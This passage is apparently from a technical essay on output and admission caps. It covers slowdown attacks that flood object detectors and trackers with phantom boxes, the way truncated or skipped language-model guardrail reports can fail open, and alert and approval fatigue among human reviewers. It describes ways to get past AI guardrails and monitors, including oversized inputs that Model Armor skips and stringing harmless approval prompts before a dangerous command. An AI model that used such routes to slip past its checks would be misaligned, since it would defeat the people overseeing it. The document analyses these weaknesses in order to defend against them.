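The first two are admission caps and the third is an output cap. An attacker who raises the scores can get any number of candidates past the confidence filter, so it isn't a cap. The software also has a time limit, after which it skips the remaining images in a batch. This limits the delay, but every object in those images is missing from the report.

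Suppression takes longest when no boxes overlap enough to be discarded. It then compares the first of n boxes with n − 1 others, the second with n − 2, and so on, which makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. That is 4,950 for 100 candidates and about 200 million for 20,000. If suppression stopped once it had kept 300 boxes, 20,000 candidates would need at most 300 × 20,000, or 6 million, comparisons. But the version Ultralytics uses doesn't stop early, so lowering the final limit doesn't make it faster.

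The final list favors boxes with high confidence, which is the model's estimate of how likely a box is to contain an object. This score doesn't account for how dangerous it would be to miss the object. A parked van may score 0.9 and a child half hidden behind it 0.3. In the slot model, the child stays in the report only if fewer than 300 other boxes score higher.

### Attacks that add phantom boxes

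Daedalus, a 2019 attack, aimed to make the detector's output useless. Suppression discards only boxes that overlap, so Daedalus made the boxes small enough that most survived, which filled the final list with densely packed false detections. The attack was also demonstrated with printed posters.

Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, had a different aim. They wanted to slow the detector down while it continued to find the original objects, so that the attack would go unnoticed for longer. Daedalus needed a new alteration for each image, whereas they computed a single pattern that they could add to every frame of a video. They trained the pattern to increase the number of candidates, shrink the boxes and preserve the original detections. These goals conflict, as their results for YOLOv5 on driving images show:

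| Setting | Candidates entering suppression | Suppression time | Original objects still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80 | 2.2 ms | 100% |
| Balanced | 9,000 | 13 ms | 77% |
| Slowdown only | 19,200 | 37.1 ms | 18% |

The balanced setting increased the total processing time by 45%. Shapira and colleagues also report that the third setting slowed a video from about 40 to 16 frames per second. But with that setting the detector missed 82% of the objects, which is a more serious problem than the slowdown and would probably be noticed.

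The video test fits the simple delay model from the first section. Suppression normally took 3 of the 24.7 milliseconds per frame, about 12%, and the attack made it take 13.5 times as long. The model predicts that each frame would take 1 + 0.12 × 12.5, or 2.5, times the normal time. The measured time was 62.2 milliseconds, which is also 2.5 times the normal time.

*Overload* (2023) extended the idea to edge devices, small computers that run a detector inside a camera or vehicle. Researchers had paid little attention to how long suppression takes, because they usually tested detectors with clean images on powerful hardware, where that time is negligible. *Overload* raised the scores of candidates across the image and used a method called spatial attention to direct the attack to particular regions. The attack made processing one image take up to ten times as long.

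A later attack, Groundswell, shows the same conflict as Phantom Sponges between making the detector miss its deadline and leaving most of the objects visible. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, its most aggressive setting increased the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000 and the total time from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, but the detector then found only 18% of the original objects. A more careful setting preserved 64% of them, but the total time was only 24 milliseconds, which was within the 30 milliseconds that Groundswell's designers considered acceptable for a self-driving car.

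Attackers can create phantom objects without access to the digital image. Muller, Song and colleagues did so with a projector in an attack called DetStorm. According to the survey, the attack increased the number of detected objects by an average of 506% and caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds.

### How well the attacks work in practice

In *Latency NMS Attacks* (2025), Monteuuis, Chen and Petit tested whether such attacks would matter outside the laboratory. Their evaluation framework, EVADE, covered four attacks (Daedalus, Overload, Phantom Sponges and an improved version of Phantom Sponges), seven hardware platforms, 15 YOLO models and three datasets. They concluded that the attacks didn't produce the claimed slowdowns, and the delays they did find were short enough for the tasks that depend on the detector.

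The attacks didn't transfer between YOLO versions, or even between sizes of the same version, so an attacker has to know exactly which model the victim uses. The fixed patterns also didn't work on a different dataset, even when both datasets consisted of driving images. They still worked after the model was converted to another file format.

An attack that transfers poorly to another detector can still hide objects without filling any list. When Shapira and colleagues applied a pattern made for YOLOv5 to two older versions, only five to ten candidates reached suppression, so the pattern didn't slow them down. But the older versions also found only 5% to 10% of the original objects.

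EVADE inferred its conclusion about hardware rather than timing every attack on every platform. It measured how long suppression takes for different numbers of artificial candidates, then checked whether a model could produce enough of them to exceed a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds. A model could not do so when suppression ran on a graphics processor. On an ordinary processor, YOLOv5's 25,000 candidates could push suppression to two seconds, while YOLOv8's 8,000 kept it below half a second. A lower maximum number of candidates therefore protects against slowdown in a way that the final limit doesn't.

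All four attacks originally used a final limit of 30,000, which EVADE describes as unrealistic for most applications. With the default of 300, the attacks still left 152 to 300 boxes in the report. With a limit of 10, they left 6 to 8, close to the 5 boxes the detector reported for normal images under the same limit.

A limit of 10 guarantees only that the list has at most 10 boxes, all of which could be phantoms, so the lower count does not show a recovery. The figures are also a little odd, since an image with 300 reported boxes should still have 10 after the cut. The two sets of numbers may come from different images.

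A limit of 10 boxes also makes a detector miss objects in crowded scenes when there is no attacker. EVADE uses this limit because 10 was the largest number of objects in any single test image. At a crossing with 40 pedestrians, the detector would report at most 10 of them.

### How many real objects survive at the default limit

The results described so far don't show how many real objects remain in a list of 300 when phantom boxes can take their places. Phantom Sponges measured its 77% with a limit of 30,000, which left room for every box, so the missing 23% were lost because the altered image disrupted detection. A limit of 300 could only lower the 77%.

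The phantoms might not push many real objects out of the report. Phantom Sponges only rewards candidates for reaching the confidence threshold, so many of its phantoms probably score just above 0.25. A clearly visible car with a score of 0.8 would rank above them, though a distant or half-hidden pedestrian with a score of 0.3 would be more likely to be cut. When an attack leaves only 152 boxes in the report, the final limit removes nothing, unless 152 is an average that includes some images with full lists.

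Researchers could measure how many real objects phantoms displace by running an attack once, saving the list of boxes before and after the final cut, and comparing the number of real objects in each. They would also need to report results separately for small and partly hidden objects, since an average dominated by large cars could hide losses among them.

Until somebody does this, removing phantoms before they reach the list is safer than relying on its ranking. Shapira and colleagues also recommended this, and warned that a limit on candidates or processing time might help the attacker by making the detector miss objects. EVADE tested a program that cleans up images before detection, which brought the number of reported boxes back to normal for all four attacks. JPEG compression did almost as well on one model, though the Overload attack still left 55 boxes. On another model, the Daedalus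 attack left 64. Neither test involved an attacker who had prepared for the clean-up. In a different setting, where the attack tricks a device into sending its work to a shared server, prepared attackers defeated all twelve simple image filters that researchers tried.

In *Can't Slow Me Down*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead trained the detector on attacked images so that it would ignore the phantoms. This brought its speed under attack back up from 13 to 43 frames per second on a small Nvidia computer. They point out in the supplement that these attacks also reduce accuracy.

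### Why a limit per frame doesn't protect the tracker

A car's software also has to work out where objects are going, so a second program, the tracker, links the boxes from one frame to the next. It keeps a record, called a track, for each object. For every new frame, it predicts where each tracked object should be, compares the predictions with the new boxes, and starts new tracks for boxes that match no prediction. If a track has no matching box, the tracker typically keeps it for 30 frames in case the object is only hidden behind something.

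The tracker's memory makes displacement less harmful. If phantoms push a pedestrian out of the list for a few frames, the tracker can resume the same track when the pedestrian reappears. According to the survey, an attack on the detector may need a success rate of over 98% to change what the tracker reports.

But the memory also lets a flood accumulate. The limit on boxes resets with every frame, as Suricata's alert limit does with every packet, but the tracks carry over. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) exploits this with phantoms that start new tracks and reappear before the tracker deletes those tracks. With a limit of 300 boxes and a memory of 30 frames, the tracker could hold about 9,000 tracks (30 × 300). It would then have to compare each track with each of 300 boxes, or 2.7 million pairs, compared with 400 pairs for 20 tracks and 20 boxes.

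*TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. Although the detector reported at most 500 boxes per frame, the average number of tracks rose from 20.5 to 1,678, and tracking time rose from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds per frame.

Across four trackers, two datasets and three graphics cards, Ma and colleagues found that their attack lengthened total processing time by an average of 28.4 times its normal value. They then simulated two traffic situations with Apollo, Baidu's software for self-driving cars. The car crashed in 76 of 80 runs (95%), compared with about 30% under two older attacks that slow only the detector. Ma and colleagues added the measured delay to the car's software but didn't show it the attacked images, so the simulation didn't test how the car would react to hundreds of phantom obstacles,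 including whether it would brake for them.

*SlowPerception* (2024) later used a projector to produce a similar flood in real driving environments. Processing took an average of 2.5 seconds, with 1,918 tracks in memory.

### Detectors without suppression

Newer detectors learn to produce one box per object and don't need suppression. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) describes this design for YOLO26. The design removes the step that Phantom Sponges and Overload slow down, but the number of boxes is still limited. According to *GTR* (2026), which compares the speed of many detectors, YOLO26 and YOLOv10 select the highest-scoring boxes inside the network. RT-DETR, another detector of this kind, has exactly 300 places for objects built into its network.

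Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked all three detectors in *TrackFlood*. The detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal because they do the same amount of computation for every image, but the phantoms still reached the tracker. With image changes too small for people to see, the whole system took 9% to 47% longer with ByteTrack, a common tracker, but still met every 33-millisecond deadline. With changes four times as strong and a slower tracker, it took up to 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline.

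Even the strongest reported flood against YOLOv10 produced an average of 238 boxes per frame, so most frames probably stayed below 300. A final limit of 300 boxes would have displaced few objects, if any, but it would also have done little to protect the tracker.

Many of the phantoms were objects that don't belong on a road. In one example, the detector reported chairs, umbrellas and a dining table. A car could discard such classes before it applies any limit, which would free places for real objects with almost no downside. An attacker could respond by producing only phantom cars and pedestrians, but TrackFlood didn't test whether that works as well.

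### The price of a tighter limit

To protect the tracker, Gu and colleagues placed another limit between the detector and the tracker. They tested different sizes under the weaker, invisible attack:

| Detector | Boxes admitted per frame | Share of normal detections kept | Total time under attack, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | No extra limit | 100% | 1.08 times |
| RT-DETR | 40 | 97% | 1.07 times |
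| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06 times |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01 times |
| YOLO26 | No extra limit | 100% | 1.17 times |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10 times |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03 times |

With a limit of 10 boxes, RT-DETR ran almost as fast under attack as it did without one, but the tracker received only 42% of its normal detections. That loss outweighs the benefit, because the attack had slowed the system by only 8% and caused no missed deadlines. The limit also discards these detections when there is no attack. During an attack, phantoms can fill some of the 10 places, so the share of real objects that get through could be even lower.

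However, the 42% is a share of detections, not of real objects. On the same frames, RT-DETR normally reported 22.8 boxes per frame and YOLO26 only 6. With a limit of 10, the tracker received 9.6 boxes per frame from RT-DETR, more than YOLO26 produced without a limit. Some of the discarded boxes may have been duplicates, mistakes or objects too far away to matter. TrackFlood doesn't measure which real objects were lost, so the share of real objects lost could be much smaller than 58%, but it could still include an important one, such as a nearby cyclist.

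Gu and colleagues also tried dividing the image into a grid and allowing at most three boxes per region. A phantom in the sky then can't displace a pedestrian on the road, much as decoys for one Elastic rule can't use up another rule's alerts. But real objects are often close together, so the limit also discards some of them. Under this rule, RT-DETR kept only 33% of its normal detections and YOLO26 kept 88%.

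All these limits rank boxes by confidence, so an attacker who knows the limit could try to give the phantoms higher scores than the real objects, a weakness that Gu and colleagues acknowledge. If this worked, the tracker would still be fast, but it would track phantoms instead of real objects.

### Limits inside the tracker

A limit in front of the tracker can't stop tracks from accumulating over several frames. TrackShield therefore adds three measures inside ByteTrack. The first limits how many tracks and boxes the tracker compares in each of its three matching rounds. In the main test, the limits were 24 tracks and 20 boxes for the first round, 4 and 19 for the second, and 2 and 4 for the third. The tracker could then compare at most 564 pairs per frame (480 + 76 + 8).

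The other two measures take effect when the number of tracks or unmatched boxes looks abnormal. TrackShield then allows at most 15 new tracks per frame and, if the problem persists, deletes tracks that are very new or poorly supported.

| Test on the Jetson | Average number of tracks | Tracking time | Frames that took over 50 ms in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 20.5 | 3.3 ms | 0% |
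| SlowTrack, no defence | 1,678 | 139.9 ms | 100% |
| SlowTrack, matching limits only | 490 | 12.6 ms | 79.6% |
| SlowTrack, all three measures | 1.8 | 6.3 ms | 0.7% |

In the last row, the tracker stays fast but follows about two objects instead of the usual 20. Gu and colleagues state that TrackShield keeps the tracker responsive but doesn't restore its accuracy. While active, its strictest measure deletes every new track in the same frame where the track begins. In one test, the measure was active for 341 of 400 frames and deleted all 1,361 tracks that began in them. A pedestrian who stepped into the road during those frames would not have received a lasting track.

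The tracks from before the attack also disappeared, because the detector's boxes no longer matched them. The altered images may have hidden the real objects from the detector, or phantoms with higher scores may have filled the 20 box slots. Only the second would be displacement, but the number of tracks doesn't show which happened.

The defence reduces tracking accuracy much less in normal traffic. The tracker's score fell from 57.57 to 56.51 on a standard measure that deducts for missed objects, false objects and mixed-up identities. Setting the alarm too sensitively lowers the score far more. The survey reports a fall from about 57 to 15 at the most aggressive setting, without any attack.

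On one of the seven test videos, the defence did more harm than the attack. The SlowTrack attack had little effect, raising the average number of tracks from 41.5 to 50.2 and the processing time by 6%. But the TrackShield defence cut the number of tracks to 4, less than a tenth of the normal number.

Where the limit is placed matters as much as its size. Some trackers compute a description of each object's appearance before they match it to a track. When Gu and colleagues added TrackShield to such a tracker, it still took almost 11 seconds per frame under attack, because it spent nearly all that time describing phantoms before they reached the first limit. TrackFlood's limit in front of the tracker would prevent this. TrackFlood suggests combining this limit with TrackShield but doesn't test the combination.

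TrackShield's matching limits could also provide an overflow signal. In the videos where SlowTrack worked, the tracker reached at least one limit in every attacked frame. A single overflow is weak evidence of an attack, because the designers set each limit so that about 99% of normal frames stay below it. At 30 frames per second, each limit would produce a false warning about every three seconds on average. Several overflows in a row would be better evidence, although a crowded crossing could cause them too. The car could then treat its list of obstacles as incomplete and slow down, which is the right response to either an attack or a crowd.

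## Language-model guardrails and reviewers: limits on tokens

A language model can also act as a detector. A developer gives it a text, such as a chat message or a program, with instructions on what to look for, and the model writes a report. An object detector computes all its candidate boxes before it cuts the list, but a language model writes its report one token at a time. If it reaches a token limit, the rest of the report is never written, so no program can count what is missing.

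### How a token limit becomes an output cap

The shortest kind of report is a verdict. NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.llm.output_parsers* describes software that reads the answers of several guardrail models, one of which returns a short record that labels a message "unsafe" and names the violated categories. A model that reviews code usually lists problems, with a location and an explanation for each, and a model that looks for private information marks the spans of text that contain it.

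Language models are unreliable at counting characters, so it is usually safer to have the model quote each passage and let an ordinary program find its position. The program can then mask every copy of the passage, so a password that appears fifty times takes up one item in the report. But a quotation uses more tokens than start and end positions.

Developers usually set a maximum number of tokens for the answer, which saves time and money and can also save quota. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, each request reserves tokens for its answer, and these count towards the account's limit per minute. A request that doesn't specify a maximum reserves the most the model can write, for example 64,000 tokens. With a quota of a million tokens a minute, and ignoring the prompts, an account could send 15 such requests, or 1,000 requests with a maximum of 1,000 tokens each.

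An instruction such as "report the ten most important problems" is also an output cap, although no program enforces it. The model selects problems by its own judgement of importance, which nobody can inspect the way they can read Suricata's sorting code. An answer with ten problems looks the same whether the model could have listed ten or forty. The developer can ask the model whether it left anything out, but the reply is more generated text, not a count kept by a program.

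### Why the verdict should come first

Suppose a model may write at most 1,000 tokens and each finding takes 60. Sixteen findings take 960 tokens, so the report breaks off two-thirds of the way through the seventeenth. If the verdict is supposed to come last, the model never writes it. Seventeen trivial findings are enough to cause this.

If a ten-token verdict comes first, the remaining 990 tokens still fit sixteen complete findings. Moving the verdict to the front therefore loses no complete findings in this example, and no number of decoys in the list can cause the verdict to be cut off.

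Putting the verdict first can make it less accurate, because models often judge difficult cases better after working through them in writing. Many models therefore write out their reasoning before the answer, and that reasoning counts toward the same token limit, L. If the reasoning takes R tokens, the verdict takes v and each finding takes c, the answer has room for (L − R − v)/c complete findings, rounded down. With 700 tokens of reasoning, only four findings fit. With 1,000, the model reaches the limit before it writes the verdict, even though the verdict comes first in the answer.

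A separate budget for reasoning prevents a long analysis from using up the space for the answer. The developer can also send two requests, one for the verdict and one for the list, so that a flood of findings can't affect the verdict. The model then has to read the input twice.

The order in which the model lists its findings determines which ones fit. If it works through a program from top to bottom, harmless problems near the top can displace a serious one near the bottom. Asking for the most serious problems first helps, but only to the extent that the model can rank findings it hasn't written down yet. Shorter findings help with either order. If the model gives only the type and line number of each problem, in 20 tokens, 49 findings fit after the verdict instead of 16, and the developer can ask for explanations later.

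A model can also mask a document by rewriting it with the private passages replaced. A token limit does less harm here, because text the model never wrote can't leak anything. The reader gets a document without an ending, which is annoying but hard to overlook.

### Stop reasons and unreadable answers

Services that run language models usually report why an answer ended. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* lists "stop", "length" and "content_filter" as possible reasons in Azure OpenAI, the company's service for running OpenAI's models. "Length" means the answer reached a limit, so the client knows that the report is incomplete, but not how much is missing. "Stop" means only that the model ended its answer, so a list of the ten most important problems ends with "stop" even if it leaves others out.

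The stop reason "content_filter" means that a safety filter removed some of the answer. A detector's report might set off this filter by quoting violent or hateful passages, so a client should treat this stop reason as a sign of missing findings too. When the service sends an answer in segments, the stop reason arrives with the last one, so a program that handles each finding as it arrives acts before it is clear whether the list will be complete.

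Guardrail models commonly answer in JSON, a data format that needs closing brackets. If the answer stops early, those brackets are missing, and the next program often can't read the report. Some programs repair this by adding the brackets. In the example above, that would produce a valid list of sixteen findings with no sign of a seventeenth, so the program should check the stop reason before it repairs anything.

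If the program can't find a verdict, the outcome depends on its default. For one of its reasoning models, NVIDIA provides a function that removes the reasoning, looks for the verdict, and returns "harmful" if it can't read one. A report that breaks off before the verdict should therefore fail closed. Another function in the same library searches the answer for words such as "safe", "unsafe", "yes" and "no". This works for one-word answers, but if a long report breaks off, a "no" could come from the analysis instead of the verdict.

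OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library describes the opposite default. If a guardrail fails to run, for example because the developer entered an invalid model name, the library reports that the guardrail didn't trigger, and the request continues. OpenAI calls this "Fail-Safe Mode", a confusing name for failing open. Developers can choose a strict mode that raises an error instead.

Azure OpenAI's content filter also fails open. If the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes unfiltered and returns the usual success code. The application can tell only by checking the filter results for an error message. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes similar behavior. If Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error, the platform skips the check and continues, although in blocking mode it still reports quota and permission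 problems. Both companies presumably want to keep a filter outage from taking down every application that uses the filter.

*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of denial-of-service attacks on the guardrails of AI agents, concludes that a hard token budget only moves the problem to the choice between failing open and failing closed.

### Flaws that the model doesn't report

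A higher token limit helps only if the model has more to write. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested how many flaws language models report when a program contains several. They took source files of 7,500 to 10,000 tokens in four programming languages and had a model plant one, three, five or nine flaws in each, producing 1,000 files for each combination of language and number of flaws. They then gave five models the files, definitions of 25 common types of flaw, and an instruction to list every type present.

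For files in the language C, the share of planted flaws that the models reported fell steeply:

| Model | 1 flaw | 3 flaws | 5 flaws | 9 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 62% | 54% | 46% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 95% | 60% | 50% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 91% | 55% | 44% | 39% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 53% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 24% | 21% | 15% |

Truncation can't explain these losses. The models had to answer with short codes such as CWE-79, so a complete list of nine takes perhaps 60 tokens, and each file fit in the models' context windows.

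If Llama had found each of nine flaws independently, with the same 94% probability as a single flaw, it would have listed all nine in about 60% of the files (0.944^9). It did so in 5%. The average number of flaws it reported still rose from 0.9 to 4.2 per file, or about 0.4 for each additional flaw, so it wasn't limited to a fixed number of findings.

Python doesn't fit this pattern, because the share of flaws reported fell at first but then rose. For Llama, it was 51% in files with one flaw, 40% in files with three and 59% in files with nine. For Qwen2.5-72B, it was 49%, 36% and 49%. Mistral's Python figures match its C figures to the fourth decimal place, which looks like a copying error.

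There are other reasons for caution. Pushkar and colleagues relied on the list of flaws they had asked the planting model to add. If that model sometimes added only seven of the nine, the study would count the two absent flaws as misses by the detectors. This would make files with many flaws look harder than they are. The detectors also reported almost no flaws beyond the planted ones, which is surprising because the files came from real projects that probably had flaws already. All five models are from 2024 or 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable.

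The exact figures are out of date, and part of the decline may come from how the researchers built the files. The decline is still a good reason for a team to test its own reviewer with several flaws per file instead of one. Because all the planted flaws were meant to be real, the study doesn't show whether harmless decoys would distract a model in the same way.

When a model misses a known flaw in such a test, the team can narrow down the cause:

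1. If the stop reason is "length", raise the limit and run the test again. If the flaw now appears, the cause was truncation.
2. If the answer ended normally, ask about that type of flaw alone, or give the model only the relevant part of the file. If the flaw now appears, the model can recognise it but didn't report it alongside the others.
3. If the flaw still doesn't appear, the model probably can't recognise it, and a different report format won't help.

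Asking about each type separately could also work as a routine check, but with 25 types and a 10,000-token file, the model would have to process at least 250,000 tokens instead of 10,000.

Several reviewers may also find more flaws than one reviewer would. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper in favor of AI reviewers, a human who is unsure about a change will typically say so, while a model may silently approve it. The paper recommends using several independent models and training them to admit uncertainty. If three reviewers each missed 54% of flaws independently, only 16% would get past all three. Models often miss the same flaws, so the gain would be smaller.

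The effect of requiring consensus also depends on what the reviewers must agree on. *The End of Code Review* recommends requiring consensus before approval, so one objection is enough to hold up a change. If a team instead required consensus before accepting a finding, one reviewer could keep that finding out of the report. With the same three reviewers, only about 10% of flaws would be reported.

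### Evidence that never reaches the model

When a collection of documents is too large to give to a model all at once, a search program first picks the passages that seem most relevant, often five or ten. This limit is both an output cap on the search and an admission cap on the model, which can't report a passage it never receives.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) measured how many passages a search must return to include every fact a question requires. With a million tokens of text, divided into about 5,730 passages, questions that required connecting two facts needed the top 890. This was the smallest number that worked for every question in the test, so a few difficult questions may have determined it, and a typical question could need far fewer. Even so, the top ten passages are unlikely to be enough when a search covers that much text and the answer depends on several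 passages.

More searches can make the result worse. *DetouR* (2026) tested AI agents that search repeatedly before answering a question but may pass on only ten passages. One common way to combine the search results gives a passage 1/(59 + r) points for each list in which it has rank r. A passage ranked first in one list gets 1/60, or 0.017 points, while a passage ranked tenth in two lists gets 2/69, or 0.029. A passage that only one search found therefore ranks below a mediocre one that two searches found. After the first few searches, this method dropped needed passages faster than new searches found them.

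This is displacement without an attacker, caused by the selection rule rather than the limit. When the researchers took passages from each list in turn, each search had its own share of the places, and adding searches continued to improve the result even though the limit was still ten passages.

An average score can hide such losses. *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents* (2026) tested search methods that select software tools for an AI agent, with ten results per request. Of the 7,961 requests, 4,402 needed only one tool, and the methods found it in 58% to 67% of cases. Only 533 requests needed four or more tools, so a method could fail on all of them and lose at most 6.7 percentage points of its overall score. The methods' ranking also changed with the number of tools needed, so the best method for finding one item isn't necessarily the best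 for finding three. Teams that test a detector should report results separately by the number of items to find.

### What guardrail services return above their limits

Three large cloud companies handle an exceeded limit in three different ways, according to Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, the current limits published by Google Cloud, and AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores*:

| Service | Limit | Result above the limit |
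|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Prompt Shields, which looks for attempts to manipulate a model | 10,000 characters for the user's prompt and 10,000 for documents | An error |
| Google Cloud Model Armor, filter for the same kind of attack | 65,536 tokens | A match if the filter finds one, otherwise a "skipped" status |
| AWS Bedrock guardrail checks, search for private information | 1,000 findings | A partial list with a truncation flag |

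An error is the hardest of the three to mistake for a clean result. Some gateways (programs that pass requests between applications and models) avoid errors by splitting long texts. TrueFoundry's gateway sends at most 9,500 characters at a time. *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, the documentation for the AISIX gateway, describes checking every piece in turn, with no limit on their number and no overall deadline. This avoids truncation but brings back delay. If each check takes 0.2 seconds, a text of a million characters takes 20 seconds. The pieces should also overlap, as with Google's scanner.

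Model Armor used to give less warning. According to an earlier version of Google Cloud's documentation, its filter against manipulation had a limit of 2,000 tokens, above which it became less accurate "but no error is returned". The service began to return an explicit skipped status in July 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. Falco's developers made a similar change in 2019, when they added an alert for a loss that had been silent.

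The skipped status helps only if the client acts on it. A client that blocks a text only when Model Armor reports a match will let a skipped text through, even if a filter found something. This can happen when operators set exclusion rules to ignore known false alarms, because Model Armor applies these rules only to the first 0.5 MB of a text. If a longer text contains a match that the rules don't cover in that part, the filter returns the skipped status because it can't confirm how the rules would apply to the whole text.

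Model Armor limits links separately, scanning only the first 256 in a text. Google Cloud doesn't mention a skipped status for the rest. A client can count the links itself and split or hold back a text with more than 256. Model Armor also skips files larger than 4 MB. LiteLLM, another gateway, blocks such files by default, but a single setting lets them pass unscanned.

In June 2026, AWS introduced its guardrail checks in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*. The checks for harmful content and manipulation return one score for each category the client requests, so decoys can't lengthen the report. Only the check for private information returns a list that grows with the text. AWS recommends checking very long texts in smaller segments for complete masking.

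The service doesn't block or mask anything, according to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, so each application has to decide how to handle a truncated list. AWS's *GuardrailChecksSensitiveInformationResult* lists the truncation flag as optional. If a response has 1,000 findings and no flag, the client should assume there may be more.

LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* describes a gateway that blocks any request for which AWS returns a truncated list of findings. By default, LiteLLM also blocks a request if any finding has a confidence score of at least 0.5, but this check can miss findings left out of the list. For example, the list could contain 1,000 findings with scores of 0.3 and omit a real card number with a score of 0.9. Blocking every request with a truncated list covers that case, whichever findings AWS keeps.

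## Human reviewers: limited attention as the last cap

If a list of findings is truncated, a gateway can send the text to a human reviewer instead of blocking it. Raising the alert limit in Suricata or Elastic also gives reviewers more to read. In both cases, the new limit is how much reviewers can read in their fixed hours, and nothing counts the alerts they skip.

### Eighteen true alerts among a thousand

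Suppose a detector examines a million events a day, 20 of them malicious. It raises an alert for 90% of the malicious events and 0.1% of the harmless ones. That makes 18 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 1.8% of the alerts are true. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson assumed similar volumes and argued that the false-alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness when attacks are rare.

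Catching all 20 malicious events would barely raise the share of true alerts, to 2%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 15%. For half of the alerts to be true, the detector could flag only about one in 55,000 harmless events.

Suppose an attacker adds 9,000 decoys that each trigger an alert. The number of events grows by less than 1%, but the number of alerts grows almost tenfold, and the share of alerts that are true falls to 0.18%. At five minutes per alert, the time needed to read them all rises from 85 hours to 835.

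Two analysts working eight hours each can read about 200 alerts a day at that speed. If they pick alerts at random, they have a 98% chance of opening at least one of the 18 true alerts on a normal day. The decoys reduce that chance to 30%. A good ranking would improve both figures, but analysts who start at the top of the list are as exposed to decoys as a detector with a first-come cap.

### Too little time, distrust and lapses of attention

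Alert fatigue is a loose term for several problems. Analysts may run out of time before opening the real alert. They may open it but miss what it shows. Or they may reasonably decide to ignore alerts of this kind because they have learned that these are nearly always false.

Decoys can make it reasonable for an analyst to ignore alerts. Suppose investigating an alert costs $20, and investigating a true one prevents $5,000 of damage on average. If 1.8% of alerts are true, each investigation prevents an average of $90 of damage, so it is worth doing. If decoys lower that share to 0.18%, the average falls to $9, and investigating is no longer worthwhile. This is true even for a well-rested analyst with plenty of time, so more staff or shorter shifts wouldn't help, but a way to tell decoys from true alerts would.

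For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centers, the teams that monitor a company's alerts, and interviewed 21. Many alarms that practitioners called false came from rules that worked as intended but matched legitimate behavior, such as an administrator's maintenance script. This supports the distrust explanation, but the study collected opinions and didn't measure how many real attacks the analysts missed.

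Hospitals have better measurements. In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed 17 papers on drug safety warnings and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. An override can be correct, since the doctor may already know about the interaction and have decided to accept it. The override rate therefore reflects the quality of the warnings more than the doctors' attention.

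Ancker and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the explanations, using records from 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder they received during a patient's visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats. If they had grown numb to familiar messages, their response to newly introduced alerts should have declined over time, but it didn't. The results fit overload and distrust of uninformative reminders better than gradual numbness. The clinicians weren't randomly assigned to different numbers of reminders, though, and patients who trigger many may differ in other ways.

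Bonafide and colleagues filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 patients in a children's hospital. Only about half a percent of the 11,745 alarms required action. The nurses responded faster to patients who had already had an alarm that required action, which suggests they were judging how far to trust each monitor. They also responded more slowly as their shift went on, which looks more like tiredness. Both effects can occur on the same ward, and they can't be distinguished from the average response time alone.

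Laboratory experiments on visual search come closest to measuring lapses of attention. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff later found that much of the increase disappeared in their task if people could correct their last answer, so some misses were hasty button presses. In a harder task with simulated X-ray images of luggage, Wolfe's group found that the increase persisted even when people could make such corrections.

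These volunteers looked at every image, so lack of time and skipped alerts don't explain their misses. If the effect carries over to security alerts, the decoys in the example would cause analysts to open fewer real alerts and make them more likely to dismiss the ones they did open.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Coding agents create the same problem for the developers who use them. The coding agent Claude Code can ask the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

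Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Neither figure proves that users are careless, because most commands are routine, and if 97% of them are safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%.

A better test includes commands that are known to be dangerous. Anthropic compared manual review with auto mode, in which a classifier decides which commands to block. The website Hyrax reports the following results:

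| Reviewer | Dangerous commands blocked, out of 1,053 | Change during a session |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 (13.6%) | From about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts |
| Classifier | 937 (89%) | None |

The classifier's steady rate suggests that the later commands weren't simply harder to recognise. The testers may have done worse because their attention lapsed, or because they made a reasonable inference, since someone who has seen fifty harmless prompts has reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. Either way, an attacker would benefit from making an agent ask many harmless questions before a dangerous one.

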